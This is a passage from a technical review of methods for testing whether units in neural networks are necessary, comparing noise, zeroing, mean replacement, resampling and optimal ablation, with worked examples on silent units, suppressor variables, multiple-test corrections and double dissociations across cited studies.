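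If researchers test 100 sets of units at a threshold of 0.05 and none is special, about five will still appear significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here. With *M* random controls, *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(1 + *M*), so each set would need at least 1,999 controls to have any chance of passing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than *k* × 0.05/*m*, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Hod and colleagues used this procedure, with an effective threshold of 0.025.

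A p-value does not measure how much more damage the identified units do than the controls. If 199 control sets each reduce accuracy by between 1 and 3 points, an identified set that reduces it by 3.1 points gets *p* = 0.005, and so does one that reduces it by 40. A useful report gives *p* along with the damage from the identified units, the average damage from the controls and the spread between control sets.

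### Clusters of units in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary image classifiers contain groups of units that specialise in part of the task. Instead of looking for units related to a concept, they divided each network into clusters. They treated the network as a graph with units as its points, and used an algorithm that puts strongly connected points together. In one version, the strength of a connection came from the weights between two units, and in the other from the correlation between their activations. They ran each version both on the whole network and layer by layer, then analysed the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. (In convolutional networks, which apply the same detector across an image, they treated each detector as one unit.)

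The researchers lesioned a cluster by setting all the weights into and out of its units to zero, rather than by injecting noise. They measured how much accuracy fell on test images that they had not used to form the clusters, then repeated the lesion and measurement with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. They skipped clusters that consisted of one unit or filled a whole layer.

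With 19 controls, no single cluster could have a p-value below 0.05, so Hod and colleagues combined the clusters in each network. They gave each cluster a percentile, with a low value meaning it did more damage than most of its controls, and averaged the negative logarithms of the percentiles. This average, which they called the Fisher statistic, would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random sets. For the smaller architectures, they trained five networks per condition and combined the results.

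They tested importance in 20 combinations of network type and clustering method. After correction for multiple tests, the Fisher statistic was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of them. This looks like strong evidence that the clusters are important, but the effect sizes complicate it. For each cluster, the researchers calculated

2*x* ÷ (*x* + *μ*)

where *x* is the damage from the cluster and *μ* is the average damage from its controls. The result is 1 when the two are equal. The average over clusters was below 1 in 13 of the 20 combinations. In one set of networks trained on small photographs, the p-value was 4 × 10⁻⁸ but the average was only 0.68. For a single cluster, a value of 0.68 would mean about half as much damage as its average control.

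These results are compatible because the logarithm gives much more weight to clusters that do unusually large damage. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 controls contributes about 3.7 to the average, while one that does less than all 19 contributes 0.03. If half the clusters in a network were of each kind, the Fisher statistic would be about 1.9, far above chance, even though clusters would be no more likely than random sets to be damaging. Hod and colleagues concluded that their method finds some important clusters but that the typical cluster is not especially important. The method is therefore useful for screening a network, but a claim about one particular cluster would need many more than 19 controls.

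Two further features of the design limit the conclusion. The researchers did not match controls on variance or weight, so disrupting some clusters may do more damage only because their units have larger weights. The effect size also depended on training, with the average rising from 0.68 to 1.03 when they trained the networks for small photographs without dropout or a penalty on large weights.

### Matching lesions by the damage they do

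Roll and colleagues tested whether damaging a language model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, produces different language errors from damaging its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They used five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero, so it targeted weights rather than units and added no noise. The models then answered 20 prompts, and another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms based on those of aphasia, such as unclear meaning or getting stuck on a phrase.

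The rates of the 21 symptoms formed a profile for each lesion, and the distance between two profiles was the square root of the summed squared differences in those rates. When the researchers compared lesions in the same model and layer and at the same severity, the average profiles for feed-forward and attention damage were 3.73 percentage points apart. This difference might simply have arisen because one kind of lesion was larger than the other, so they tried several ways of ruling that out.

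Roll and colleagues matched their random control to the targeted lesion only by the number of weights set to zero. In the first 13 layers of one model, zeroing all the weights in one of the attention matrices cut the average response to about a tenth of its normal length, while zeroing the same number of random weights left the length almost unchanged. In one scoring of the answers, however, 80% had at least one symptom after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random ones, so the apparent importance of the targeted weights depended on the measure. With only three random draws, the p-value could not fall below 0.25. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing equal numbers of weights may not disturb the model equally.

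They therefore tried matching lesions by their effects. To match visible damage, they paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion of the same model, layer and severity whose answers were closest in length. The average profiles were still 3.25 points apart. Matching on the number of symptoms instead left a gap of 4.60 points, so the two kinds of lesion differed in which symptoms they caused as well as how many.

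In two of the models, they also matched lesions by output divergence, which measures how far a lesion shifted the predicted next-token probabilities. Across 96 pairs of lesions, each within the same model and layer, the typical pair differed by about 5% in divergence, but the median distance between profiles was 28.3 points. Matching on the change in the model's internal state, measured in the last layer at the last token, gave the same median, and matching on both measures gave 27.2.

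These distances are hard to interpret because they describe individual pairs, whereas the 3.73 points came from averages over hundreds of lesions, in which random differences partly cancel. A distance is also never negative, so even two lesions of the same kind will have some distance between them. In a separate check on one model, the researchers repeated lesions with different random choices of which weights to remove. Profiles for the same type of matrix were 13.5 points apart on average, compared with 17.3 points between an attention matrix and the feed-forward ones. Random choice could therefore account for much of the distance between matched pairs. A better baseline would be the distance between pairs of attention lesions matched in the same way.

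The number of models also limits how small the p-value can be. Across the 360 combinations of model, layer and severity, the difference between attention and feed-forward damage had a p-value of 0.0004. When Roll and colleagues averaged the differences within each model before testing, all five models differed in the same general direction, but *p* was 0.091. Their test compares the observed result with the results of reversing the signs of the models' differences in every possible combination. Five models allow only 32 patterns of signs, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always give the same distance. With *M* = 32 and *b* = 2, the earlier formula gives 3/33, or 0.091, which is the lowest value the test could produce. The p-value of 0.333 for the three model families is also the minimum, 3/9. Neither p-value is evidence against the finding, but five models were too few to establish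 that it holds for models in general.

A noise test of necessity can borrow only part of this design. Matching on output divergence makes sense for Roll and colleagues because they were asking what kind of damage each lesion does. If a researcher is asking whether identified units do *more* damage than random ones, this matching would remove the difference they want to measure. It is safer to match on the disturbance that reaches the next layer, before the rest of the network has acted on it. Matching on output divergence is still useful for testing specificity, since it can show whether two equally disruptive sets of units affect different tasks.

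## How noise differs from zeroing, averaging or swapping activations

Researchers can choose how to intervene on the units, but they must treat identified and control units the same way. Many studies set each unit's activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input instead of using noise. These interventions differ in what they remove from the network and what they put in its place, so the same units can look vital under one and unimportant under another.

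### Four replacements

Zeroing sets a unit's activation to 0 on every input. This removes all the information the unit carries about the input, along with its average contribution to the next layer. If the activation averages 5 and the outgoing weight is 2, zeroing lowers the receiving unit's sum by 10 on average.

Mean replacement sets the activation to its average over a reference data set. This removes the same information as zeroing but leaves unchanged the average weighted sum at each unit that receives the activation.

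Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input. This removes information about the current input and adds information about the other one, so the result depends on which other input is used. Suppose a network relies entirely on one unit to sort reviews into positive and negative. If the unit is zeroed, the network gives every review the same answer and gets half of a balanced test set right. It also gets half right if the unit's values come from randomly chosen reviews, but none right if they always come from a review of the opposite kind. The unit is equally necessary in all three cases, but in the last one the network receives a misleading signal instead of an uninformative one.

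Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson described in 2024, uses the constant that does the least damage. If *L*(*x*, *c*) is the loss on input *x* with the unit fixed at *c*, the researcher chooses

*c*\* = the value of *c* that minimises the average of *L*(*x*, *c*) over all inputs *x*

Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage than *c*\* on the data used to choose *c*\*. Resampling from random inputs cannot do less damage either, because it draws a random constant for each input, and the average loss over many constants cannot be lower than the loss with the best one. All these replacements remove the same information about the current input, so any damage beyond that of *c*\* must come from the values the researcher inserted.

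The drawback is the extra computation, since a randomisation test with 199 control sets needs a separate optimisation for each set and another for the identified units. With 100 units, the researcher also fits 100 numbers to the loss, which might correct some of the intact network's own errors and so understate the damage. Measuring the damage on fresh data partly protects against this.

Additive noise leaves part of the original signal in place, unlike the other four methods. To compare them, suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the 10% of inputs that contain a concept and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1 and its standard deviation, *s*, is 3. A later unit registers the concept whenever this activation is above a threshold. Without intervention, it makes no errors with a threshold of 0.5 or 5.

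| Intervention | Information left about the current input | What it adds | Errors, threshold 0.5 | Errors, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | None | A constant that may be far from the unit's usual values | 10% | 10% |
| Mean replacement | None | A constant that the unit may never produce | 90% | 10% |
| Resampling from a random input | None | A signal from another input | 18% | 18% |
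| Optimal ablation | None | The constant that does the least damage | 10% | 10% |
| Additive noise, σ = *s* | Some, often most | A random signal | 39% | 5% |

With the lower threshold, mean replacement makes the later unit register the concept on every input, because the average of 1 is above 0.5. Noise causes nearly four times as many errors as zeroing at one threshold and about half as many at the other, even though the unit carries the same information at both thresholds. We therefore cannot rank these interventions from mild to severe without knowing how later layers use the activation.

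### Unnatural activations

Mean replacement does so badly in this example because the unit never normally produces a 1. Training adjusts later layers to the activations they usually receive, so their response to other values is hard to predict. The measured damage then combines the loss of the unit's information with the disruption caused by the unfamiliar value.

To separate the two effects in a simple case, suppose a unit's activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the later layers just add it to the output. With squared-error loss, zeroing the unit raises the average loss by 26, with 25 from the shift in the mean and 1 from the lost variation. Mean replacement raises it by 1. Resampling raises it by 2, half from the lost variation and half from the other input's variation. Adding noise with σ = *s* raises it by 1, the same as mean replacement, although much of the signal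 remains. Two interventions can therefore raise the loss equally while removing different amounts of information.

Zeroing many units at once can cause a very large shift in the input to a later unit. Suppose 100 units with an average activation of 5 feed one receiving unit through weights of 0.1. Zeroing them lowers the receiving unit's sum by 50. Adding independent noise with σ = 1 to each unit typically moves the sum by only 0.1 × √100, or 1, because the random errors partly cancel. If some weights are negative, the shifts from zeroing partly cancel too.

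Combinations of activations can also be unnatural. If two units always have the same sign, independent noise will sometimes give them opposite signs, and so will resampling each from a different input. Copying both values from the same input keeps them consistent with each other, but they may still conflict with the units that weren't replaced, which are responding to the current input.

### A unit stuck at 1.0

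Hintze and Adami faced this problem when they disabled units in their digit-reading network, where activations lie between −1 and 1. They considered a unit whose activation is 1.0 for every image. Clamping it to 1.0 changes nothing, so the unit seems useless. Clamping it to −1.0 changes every sum it feeds into, so the unit may seem vital. For a unit stuck at −1.0, the results are reversed.

A unit that always outputs 1.0 carries no information about the input. Mean replacement and resampling both leave its output at 1.0, so they do no damage. Noise scaled to the unit's own standard deviation also has no effect, because that standard deviation is zero. Zeroing the unit shifts the sums in the units it feeds, half as far as clamping it to −1.0 does, and noise of a fixed size also disturbs the network.

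Whether the unit is necessary depends on what "necessary" means. The network may well perform worse without the constant 1.0. However, a researcher could delete the unit and add its constant contribution to each receiving sum, and the network would work exactly as before, so it does not need a unit to compute that constant.

Hintze and Adami also considered replacing the activation with a random number. They objected that the researcher would have to choose a distribution and a range, and that the random values would still pass through the rest of the network, so the unit would not really be disabled. They chose zeroing as the closest thing to removing the unit, but acknowledged that this can also have undesirable effects. Zero is the midpoint of their network's activation range. In a ReLU network, zero is the normal "off" value, so zeroing is a fairly natural intervention for units that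 are usually off but much less natural for units that are almost always on.

### Zeroing and mean replacement compared

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares zeroing with mean replacement on whole attention heads rather than single hidden units. The researchers zeroed random groups of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy on mathematics problems, and used regression to estimate each head's effect. They then disabled the five heads with the largest estimated effects.

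Zeroing these heads reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and mean replacement reduced it by 36.3. Accuracy fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points on an arithmetic test, and by 1.0 point with either method on general language tests. The gap between the two methods on GSM8K is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was about 6 points for each method. Zeroing also had a slight advantage because Bair and colleagues had used it to select the heads. When they disabled five random heads, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on GSM8K and did not fall on arithmetic. Most of the damage from disabling the mathematics heads therefore seems to have come from lost information, since it persisted when the researchers preserved the heads' average output.

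The agreement may not extend to other heads. Bair and colleagues also found a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, that affected many tasks. Zeroing one of them lowered accuracy on mathematics by 81.3 points. The model often repeated a single sentence when solving word problems, and on one set of coding problems it always wrote a function to check for prime numbers. The researchers suggest that universal heads support core functions needed for coherent language. But such strange output might also mean that zeroing had pushed later layers far outside their normal range.

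Another universal head, in the first layer, attended almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text. That token is always the same, so the head's output should be nearly constant, much like the unit stuck at 1.0. Zeroing the head still reduced accuracy on coding by 47.0 points. If its output is nearly constant, replacing it with its mean should reduce accuracy far less. Bair and colleagues' comparison covered only the mathematics heads, so it does not show whether this is true.

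In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova chose zeroing over mean replacement to test hidden units in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses according to what people would prefer. They chose it because the effects of mean replacement varied much more from one model to another. They trained 54 small models to favour helpful responses, harmless responses, or both, then zeroed the 10% of feed-forward units with the highest average activation on the relevant data. This lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7.

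That is a reasonable way to get stable measurements, but stability doesn't show that zeroing measures necessity better. Zeroing shifts units with a high average activation the most, and a shift in the same direction on every input could do consistent damage whatever information the units carry. Tanwar and Atanasova found that zeroing these units did more damage than zeroing random ones, but random units tend to have lower average activations. Controls matched on average activation would make the comparison fairer.

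In Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments, zeroing may also have disrupted the models more generally. It lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy from 98.7% to about 71% on prompts that a model should refuse, and raised it from 5.8% to about 33% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both figures moved towards the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that units serving one objective often suppress the other. However, any intervention that weakened the models' preferences would produce a similar pattern, and zeroing did move the models' scores closer to zero.

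Li and Subramani also repeated their experiments with mean replacement and reached the same conclusions as with zeroing, for both large components and individual hidden units. Their methods for selecting units had estimated the effect of another intervention, swapping in activations from a slightly altered input with a different answer. The importance of the selected units therefore does not seem to depend on one particular replacement.

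### Noise and zeroing in a model of aphasia

Yang and colleagues compared noise with zeroing in LLaVA 1.6, the multimodal model they damaged to imitate aphasia. They judged each method by how closely the damaged model's errors resembled those of patients. An intervention can produce realistic errors without showing whether the model needs particular units.

The researchers tested the model on 158 pictures that it named correctly when intact. A classifier sorted its answers into seven categories, including correct answers, words related in meaning, invented words and failures to respond. The researchers scaled the number of answers in each category up to the full test of 175 pictures, then compared the resulting profile with those of 278 people with aphasia. A category matched if the model's and patient's counts differed by no more than two standard deviations of the variation between a patient's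 own repeat tests.

The damage consisted of multiplicative noise on the weights of one layer at a time. The model named 96.5% of the pictures correctly at the mildest settings and 0.6% at the most severe. Averaged over the other settings, accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last.

For 97.8% of patients, Yang and colleagues found some combination of layer, proportion of units and noise level that matched at least six of the seven categories. This figure uses the best of 50 random draws at the best of 4,000 settings. With the median draw at the same settings, it fell to 55.8%. The match failed mainly for patients who often said a real word that sounded like the right one, an error the model rarely made.

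The comparison with zeroing used an earlier group of 81 patients. By one set of figures, noise matched at least six categories for 99.9% of patients, compared with 84.6% for a method called "ablation" and 91.1% for one called "zero". By another, the rates were 80.7%, 56.2% and 54.2%. Noise came first both times, but there are several reasons to doubt the comparison:

- The paper describes both "ablation" and "zero" as setting the selected weights to zero. If they are the same intervention, the differences between them must come from the implementation or from chance.
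- The researchers used 10 random seeds for noise, 6 for "ablation" and 9 for "zero".
- The 99.9% average conflicts with the reported range of 74 to 81 patients across seeds. If one of 10 seeds matched only 74 patients, the average could not be above 99.1%.
- Noise can vary in strength, but zeroing cannot. A search for the best match therefore had more kinds of damage to choose from with noise.

Noise can produce graded damage, which is useful for imitating patients whose impairments range from mild to severe. Yang and colleagues chose noise partly for this reason, but it does not make noise a better test of which units are necessary to the model.

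Yang and colleagues also ran a control that was much closer to a test of identified units. They ranked the units in each layer by how much their responses varied between pictures, then added noise only to the top-ranked units, which they called language units. The main analysis had used equal numbers of randomly chosen units. With the language units, 58.3% of patients matched in at least six categories, compared with 59.4% in the main analysis, a difference of 1.08 percentage points, or three patients. The researchers concluded that the match with patients did not depend on which units they damaged.

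The language units may still be more necessary than random ones. The best settings often involved most of a layer, so the language units and the random ones largely overlapped. The tolerance for a match was also wide, about 15 of 175 answers for the "correct" category, so the test could miss a moderate difference in damage. The figure of 1.08 is uncertain too. The paper says that both percentages came from 20 random draws, but one of its tables gives 59.4% for 50 draws and 62.9% for 20. If 62.9% is the right comparison, the gap is nearly 5 points. A direct test would compare naming accuracy after adding equal noise to small sets of language units and to many small random sets.

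### Noise in the input

Some studies add noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens, instead of to its hidden units. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Adding noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" corrupts everything the model computes from them. A researcher can then restore one component's normal activations and see whether the model answers "Paris" again. This is a form of activation patching, which copies activations between a normal run and a corrupted one.

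Instead of adding noise, researchers can swap the input, for example by replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". A swap keeps the input natural and changes only what differs between the two landmarks, such as their cities. Noise may also destroy what they have in common, such as the fact that both are buildings, and the noisy embeddings may not resemble those of any word. Zhang and Nanda (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss the choice between the two methods.

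Noise added to the embeddings reaches every unit that depends on the corrupted words, so the fall in performance doesn't show whether any particular unit is necessary. The evidence about individual components comes from restoring their original activations, and a component that brings back the right answer when restored is closer to sufficient than to necessary. Noise added to chosen hidden units leaves the input and all earlier layers intact, so the researcher knows where the damage began. Unnatural activations are a problem for both methods.

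### Choosing an intervention

Mean replacement is a sensible starting point for testing whether a network needs the information in a set of units. It takes little compute, removes all the information those units carry about the current input, and avoids counting the loss of a constant contribution as damage. Resampling is a useful check when the units never produce their average value. Optimal ablation is better still if the researcher has enough compute, because it excludes damage that a better choice of constant would have avoided.

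Zeroing is useful for testing what would happen if someone deleted the units, perhaps to make the network smaller. Swapping activations between two chosen inputs suits a narrower question, such as whether a unit helps the model distinguish Paris from Rome. Averaging over random inputs could dilute the effect there.

Noise is most useful for measuring how precise a signal needs to be, because zeroing, averaging and swapping can't show whether performance falls after a slight disturbance or only after a severe one. Noise alone is weaker evidence of necessity, so mean replacement is worth applying to the same identified and control units. If noise hurts performance much more in the identified units than in the controls but mean replacement does not, disruption is a likely explanation. If mean replacement shows a difference and noise does not, the noise was probably too weak to mask the signal.

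The choice of intervention also affects how to match the controls. A control set that is fair for a noise test can be unfair for zeroing, because with zeroing the average activation matters as well as the standard deviation. For units that are almost always on, the average may matter more.

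## How noise can implicate a unit that carries no information

Adding noise to a unit hides its normal signal and also creates a new one, which travels down the unit's outgoing weights and disturbs later layers even if the unit was previously silent. Hintze and Adami mention in passing that units with no function and no information can still disturb a network's outputs when they receive noise. A large fall in accuracy may therefore reflect only the strength of a unit's connections rather than what it normally contributes.

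### A silent unit

Suppose a network must output a label that is either +1 or −1, and its output is the sign of *h*₁ + 5*h*₂. Unit *h*₁ always equals the label, and unit *h*₂ is always 0. The network is therefore always right, and *h*₂ contributes nothing to its output.

Gaussian noise with σ = 1 in *h*₁ reduces accuracy to 84%, because the noise is sometimes large enough to reverse the sign. The same noise in *h*₂ is multiplied by a weight of 5, so it has a standard deviation of 5 in the sum and reduces accuracy to 58%. The test therefore makes *h*₂ look much more important than *h*₁, even though *h*₂ carries no information.

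The same mistake occurs at other noise levels. With σ = 0.2, accuracy stays at almost 100% when the noise is in *h*₁ but falls to 84% when it is in *h*₂. With σ = 3, the figures are 63% and 53%. The gap implicates the wrong unit at every level, even though a gap that persists across the damage curve usually makes a result more convincing. Averaging over more draws would only measure the gap more precisely.

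Scaled noise, mean replacement and resampling give the right answer. They leave *h*₂ unchanged, as they did the unit stuck at 1.0, so accuracy stays at 100%. When applied to *h*₁, scaled noise reduces accuracy to 84%, while mean replacement and resampling each reduce it to 50%.

Scaled noise is less reliable when the idle unit's activation varies. Suppose *h*₂ fluctuates independently of the label, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The intact network is then 97.7% accurate. Scaled noise with σ = 0.1 lowers accuracy to 92.1%, and σ = 0.2 lowers it to 81.4%. Resampling leaves accuracy at 97.7% because it swaps one irrelevant value for another, and mean replacement raises it to 100% by removing the fluctuation. A noise test alone would suggest that the network needs *h*₂, but it clearly doesn't, because it performs better with *h*₂ fixed at its mean.

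Silent units with large outgoing weights can plausibly occur in trained ReLU networks. If a unit's weighted sum is negative on every training input, its activation is always zero, and so is the gradient for its outgoing weights. Unless training also penalises large weights, those weights stay as they were when the unit stopped responding. Adding the noise before the ReLU would often avoid falsely implicating such a unit, because the ReLU blocks any noise too small to lift the sum above zero. Comparing the unit with controls that have similar outgoing weights would also help, since noise in those units would do similar damage.

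### A unit that cancels interference

The noise test wrongly implies that the silent unit is necessary. Even when a test is correct about whether a unit is necessary, it can mislead a researcher about what the unit represents.

Suppose the label *s* is +1 or −1, and an unrelated quantity *n* is +2 or −2, each value being equally likely. The network has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = *s* + *n*

*h*₂ = −*n*

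The output is the sign of *h*₁ + *h*₂. The two *n* terms cancel, so the sum is *s* and the network is always right. Unit *h*₂ depends only on *n*, so it has no mutual information with the label.

Zeroing *h*₂ leaves a sum of *s* + *n*. Since *n* is larger than *s*, it determines the sign, and accuracy falls to 50%. Resampling *h*₂ does less damage. Half the time, the other input has the same *n*, and the cancellation works as usual. Otherwise the interference doubles to +4 or −4, and the network is right by chance in half of those cases. Overall accuracy is 75%.

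| Intervention | Accuracy when applied to *h*₁ | Accuracy when applied to *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Noise scaled to the unit's own variation | 67% | 69% |
| Resampling | 50% | 75% |
| Zeroing or mean replacement | 50% | 50% |

Optimal ablation doesn't restore the network's accuracy either, because no constant value of *h*₂ gives an accuracy above 75%. The network needs *h*₂ to remove the interference from *h*₁. A unit can therefore be necessary without representing the label.

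*h*₂ is necessary only because of how the network computes its output. The possible values of *h*₁ are 3, −1, 1 and −3, and each occurs with only one label, so a more elaborate output stage could compute *s* from *h*₁ alone. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) report a different case, in which two units of an evolved network together predict an output that neither predicts alone.

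The way researchers select units can make the mistake more likely. A linear probe trained to predict *s* from both units would give them equal weights, so a researcher might select *h*₂ and then find that disrupting it harms the network. It would be wrong to conclude that *h*₂ encodes the label, even though the two results seem to confirm each other. Selecting units by their mutual information with the label would have excluded *h*₂.

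Statisticians call a variable like *h*₂ a suppressor, a term that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces to a 1974 paper by Conger. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem in brain recordings. One measurement channel might pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally strong weights. In another example, the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, compared with 0.92 for the weighted combination. The researchers warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong part of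 the brain.

Suppressors seem to be common in real data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. By the same reasoning, an image classifier might need a hidden unit that tracks brightness to recognise animals, although brightness carries no information about which animal is present.

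They also point out that changing a suppressor at its source can leave the model's output the same. In the network above, changing *n* alters both hidden units, and the changes cancel. The damage appears only when a researcher alters *h*₂ while *h*₁ still contains the original *n*.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues consider it a failing for an explanation method to credit suppressors. One of the methods they criticise is permutation feature importance, which shuffles an input feature between examples and so resembles resampling. *Scrutinizing XAI* similarly argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. That rule makes sense for someone using a model to learn about a disease, but not for a test of what the network needs, because it would class *h*₂ as unimportant even though removing it can reduce the network to guessing.

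A researcher can distinguish the two roles by keeping the interference constant. If *n* is 2 on every test input, resampling *h*₂ from those inputs doesn't reduce accuracy, because *h*₂ has the same value on all of them. Resampling *h*₁ still reduces accuracy to 50%, because *h*₁ carries the label. This is harder in a real network, where the researcher first has to work out what the interference is.

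### Damage to other tasks

Specificity is the degree to which damage is confined to the task the units are said to serve. If noise in the identified units harms every task the network performs, this is evidence of general disruption and gives little reason to link the units to one task. Testing the network on other tasks is therefore useful, in addition to adding noise to random units.

The network needs to do well on the comparison tasks. If its accuracy on a task is already close to chance, no intervention can lower it much, and the task will appear unaffected. Li and Subramani had this problem with Gemma 2 2B, one of the language models they studied. It scored only 51% on true-or-false logic questions, so they expected disabling units to have little effect on that accuracy.

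Their study is mainly about specificity and consistency (whether the same units recur across examples of a task). They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Besides individual hidden units, they tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which together numbered between 234 and 1,188 per model. They disabled these heads and blocks by zeroing and then by mean replacement, not by adding noise.

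For each task, they calculated a specificity gap:

fall in accuracy with the task's own set disabled − average fall in accuracy with another task's set disabled

Both terms measure accuracy on the same task, so differences in task difficulty do not distort the comparison. The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks. Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to rank units by their estimated effect on the output. The necessity score compares each set with random controls, as before.

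| What they disabled | Ranking method | Necessity, zeroing | Necessity, mean replacement | Specificity gap, zeroing (points) | Specificity gap, mean replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hidden units | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Hidden units | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

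A comparison with random controls alone would not have shown how small the gap was for the heads and blocks chosen by EAP-IG. The gap was small mainly because the sets for different tasks overlapped heavily, with an average overlap of 0.56 out of 1 between pairs of tasks. The sets of hidden units barely overlapped, except for two tasks that used science questions from the same benchmark.

The sets of hidden units were more specific than the sets of heads and blocks, but less consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a task's set typically covered 88.6% of the heads and blocks that mattered for a single example, but only 3.9% of the hidden units. A set of hidden units can therefore be necessary and specific while leaving out most of what the model uses on any one question.

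A component can have a meaningful role even if damaging it harms many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG sets for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended strongly to the digits in addition problems, the true and false values in logic problems, and the names in a sentence-completion task. It seems to find the important words in each task, which would explain why so many tasks depend on it.

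The gaps for hidden units also need careful interpretation because the sets differed greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected about 6,900 units for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, while the other tasks' sets averaged about 1,200. Some of that task's specificity gap could therefore reflect the larger number of units disabled. For the harder science questions, the task's own set had only about 170 units and the others averaged about 2,600, but disabling its own set still did more damage. This is stronger evidence of specificity than the size of the gap suggests. Random controls matched to each set in size, and tested on every task, would separate the effect of set size from specificity.

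### Double dissociation

If noise damages one task but not another, the first task may only be more fragile. Suppose noise in one set of units lowers accuracy on addition from 95% to 60% and leaves accuracy on grammar at 95%. If addition simply tolerates less disturbance, noise in many other units would have the same effect.

A double dissociation rules this out by finding another set with the opposite effect. Call the original set the addition units, and suppose noise in a set of "grammar units" lowers grammar accuracy to 60% and leaves addition at 95%. If the two sets differed only in how severely they disrupted the network, and more severe disruption never improved accuracy, the addition scores would imply that the addition units were more disruptive, while the grammar scores would imply the opposite. The sets must therefore differ in which task they affect.

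A double dissociation still does not show that either set of units carries information about its task. If two copies of the silent-unit network sit side by side, each performing its own task, noise with σ = 1 in one copy's silent unit lowers accuracy on that copy's task to 58% and leaves accuracy on the other task at 100%. Noise in the other silent unit does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation between two units that contribute nothing, and it reflects only where their outgoing weights lead. Mean replacement would remove the effect here, but not a double dissociation between two units that cancel interference.

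Searching for dissociations also makes it easier to find them by chance. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few with a specific video problem. A researcher who tests hundreds of sets of units on dozens of tasks runs the same risk, so held-out data and corrections for multiple tests matter here too.

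Even a reliable dissociation can be misleading if the tasks are too broad. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385, again one at a time, stopped only one game.

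These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and another did not. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. They suggest that lesioning would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

Language tasks also combine several operations. Answering a multiple-choice science question involves reading the question, recalling facts and producing the letter of an answer. When Li and Subramani used RelP to select heads and blocks, the sets for science questions and for the colour task had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86. The tasks have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so units that seem specific to science may instead be specific to choosing a letter. A researcher could check this by asking the same questions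 without the answer options.

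## How a unit that carries information can seem unnecessary

A test can also make the opposite error and find no damage when it disrupts a unit the network uses. This can happen because other units supply the same information, or because later layers make up for the loss. Some units are also hard to find because they carry information only in combination with others.

### Three copies of the label

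Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of three hidden units always equals the label, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. The table gives the network's accuracy after a researcher disrupts one, two or all three units.

| Intervention | One unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, each unit from a different input | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Resampling, all units from the same input | 100% | 50% | 50% |
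| Zeroing or mean replacement | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 96% |
| Noise, σ = 3 | 84% | 76% | 72% |

If the researcher resamples one unit, the other two still form a correct majority. If the researcher resamples two independently, the network is wrong only when both have the wrong sign, which happens a quarter of the time. Resampling all three reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

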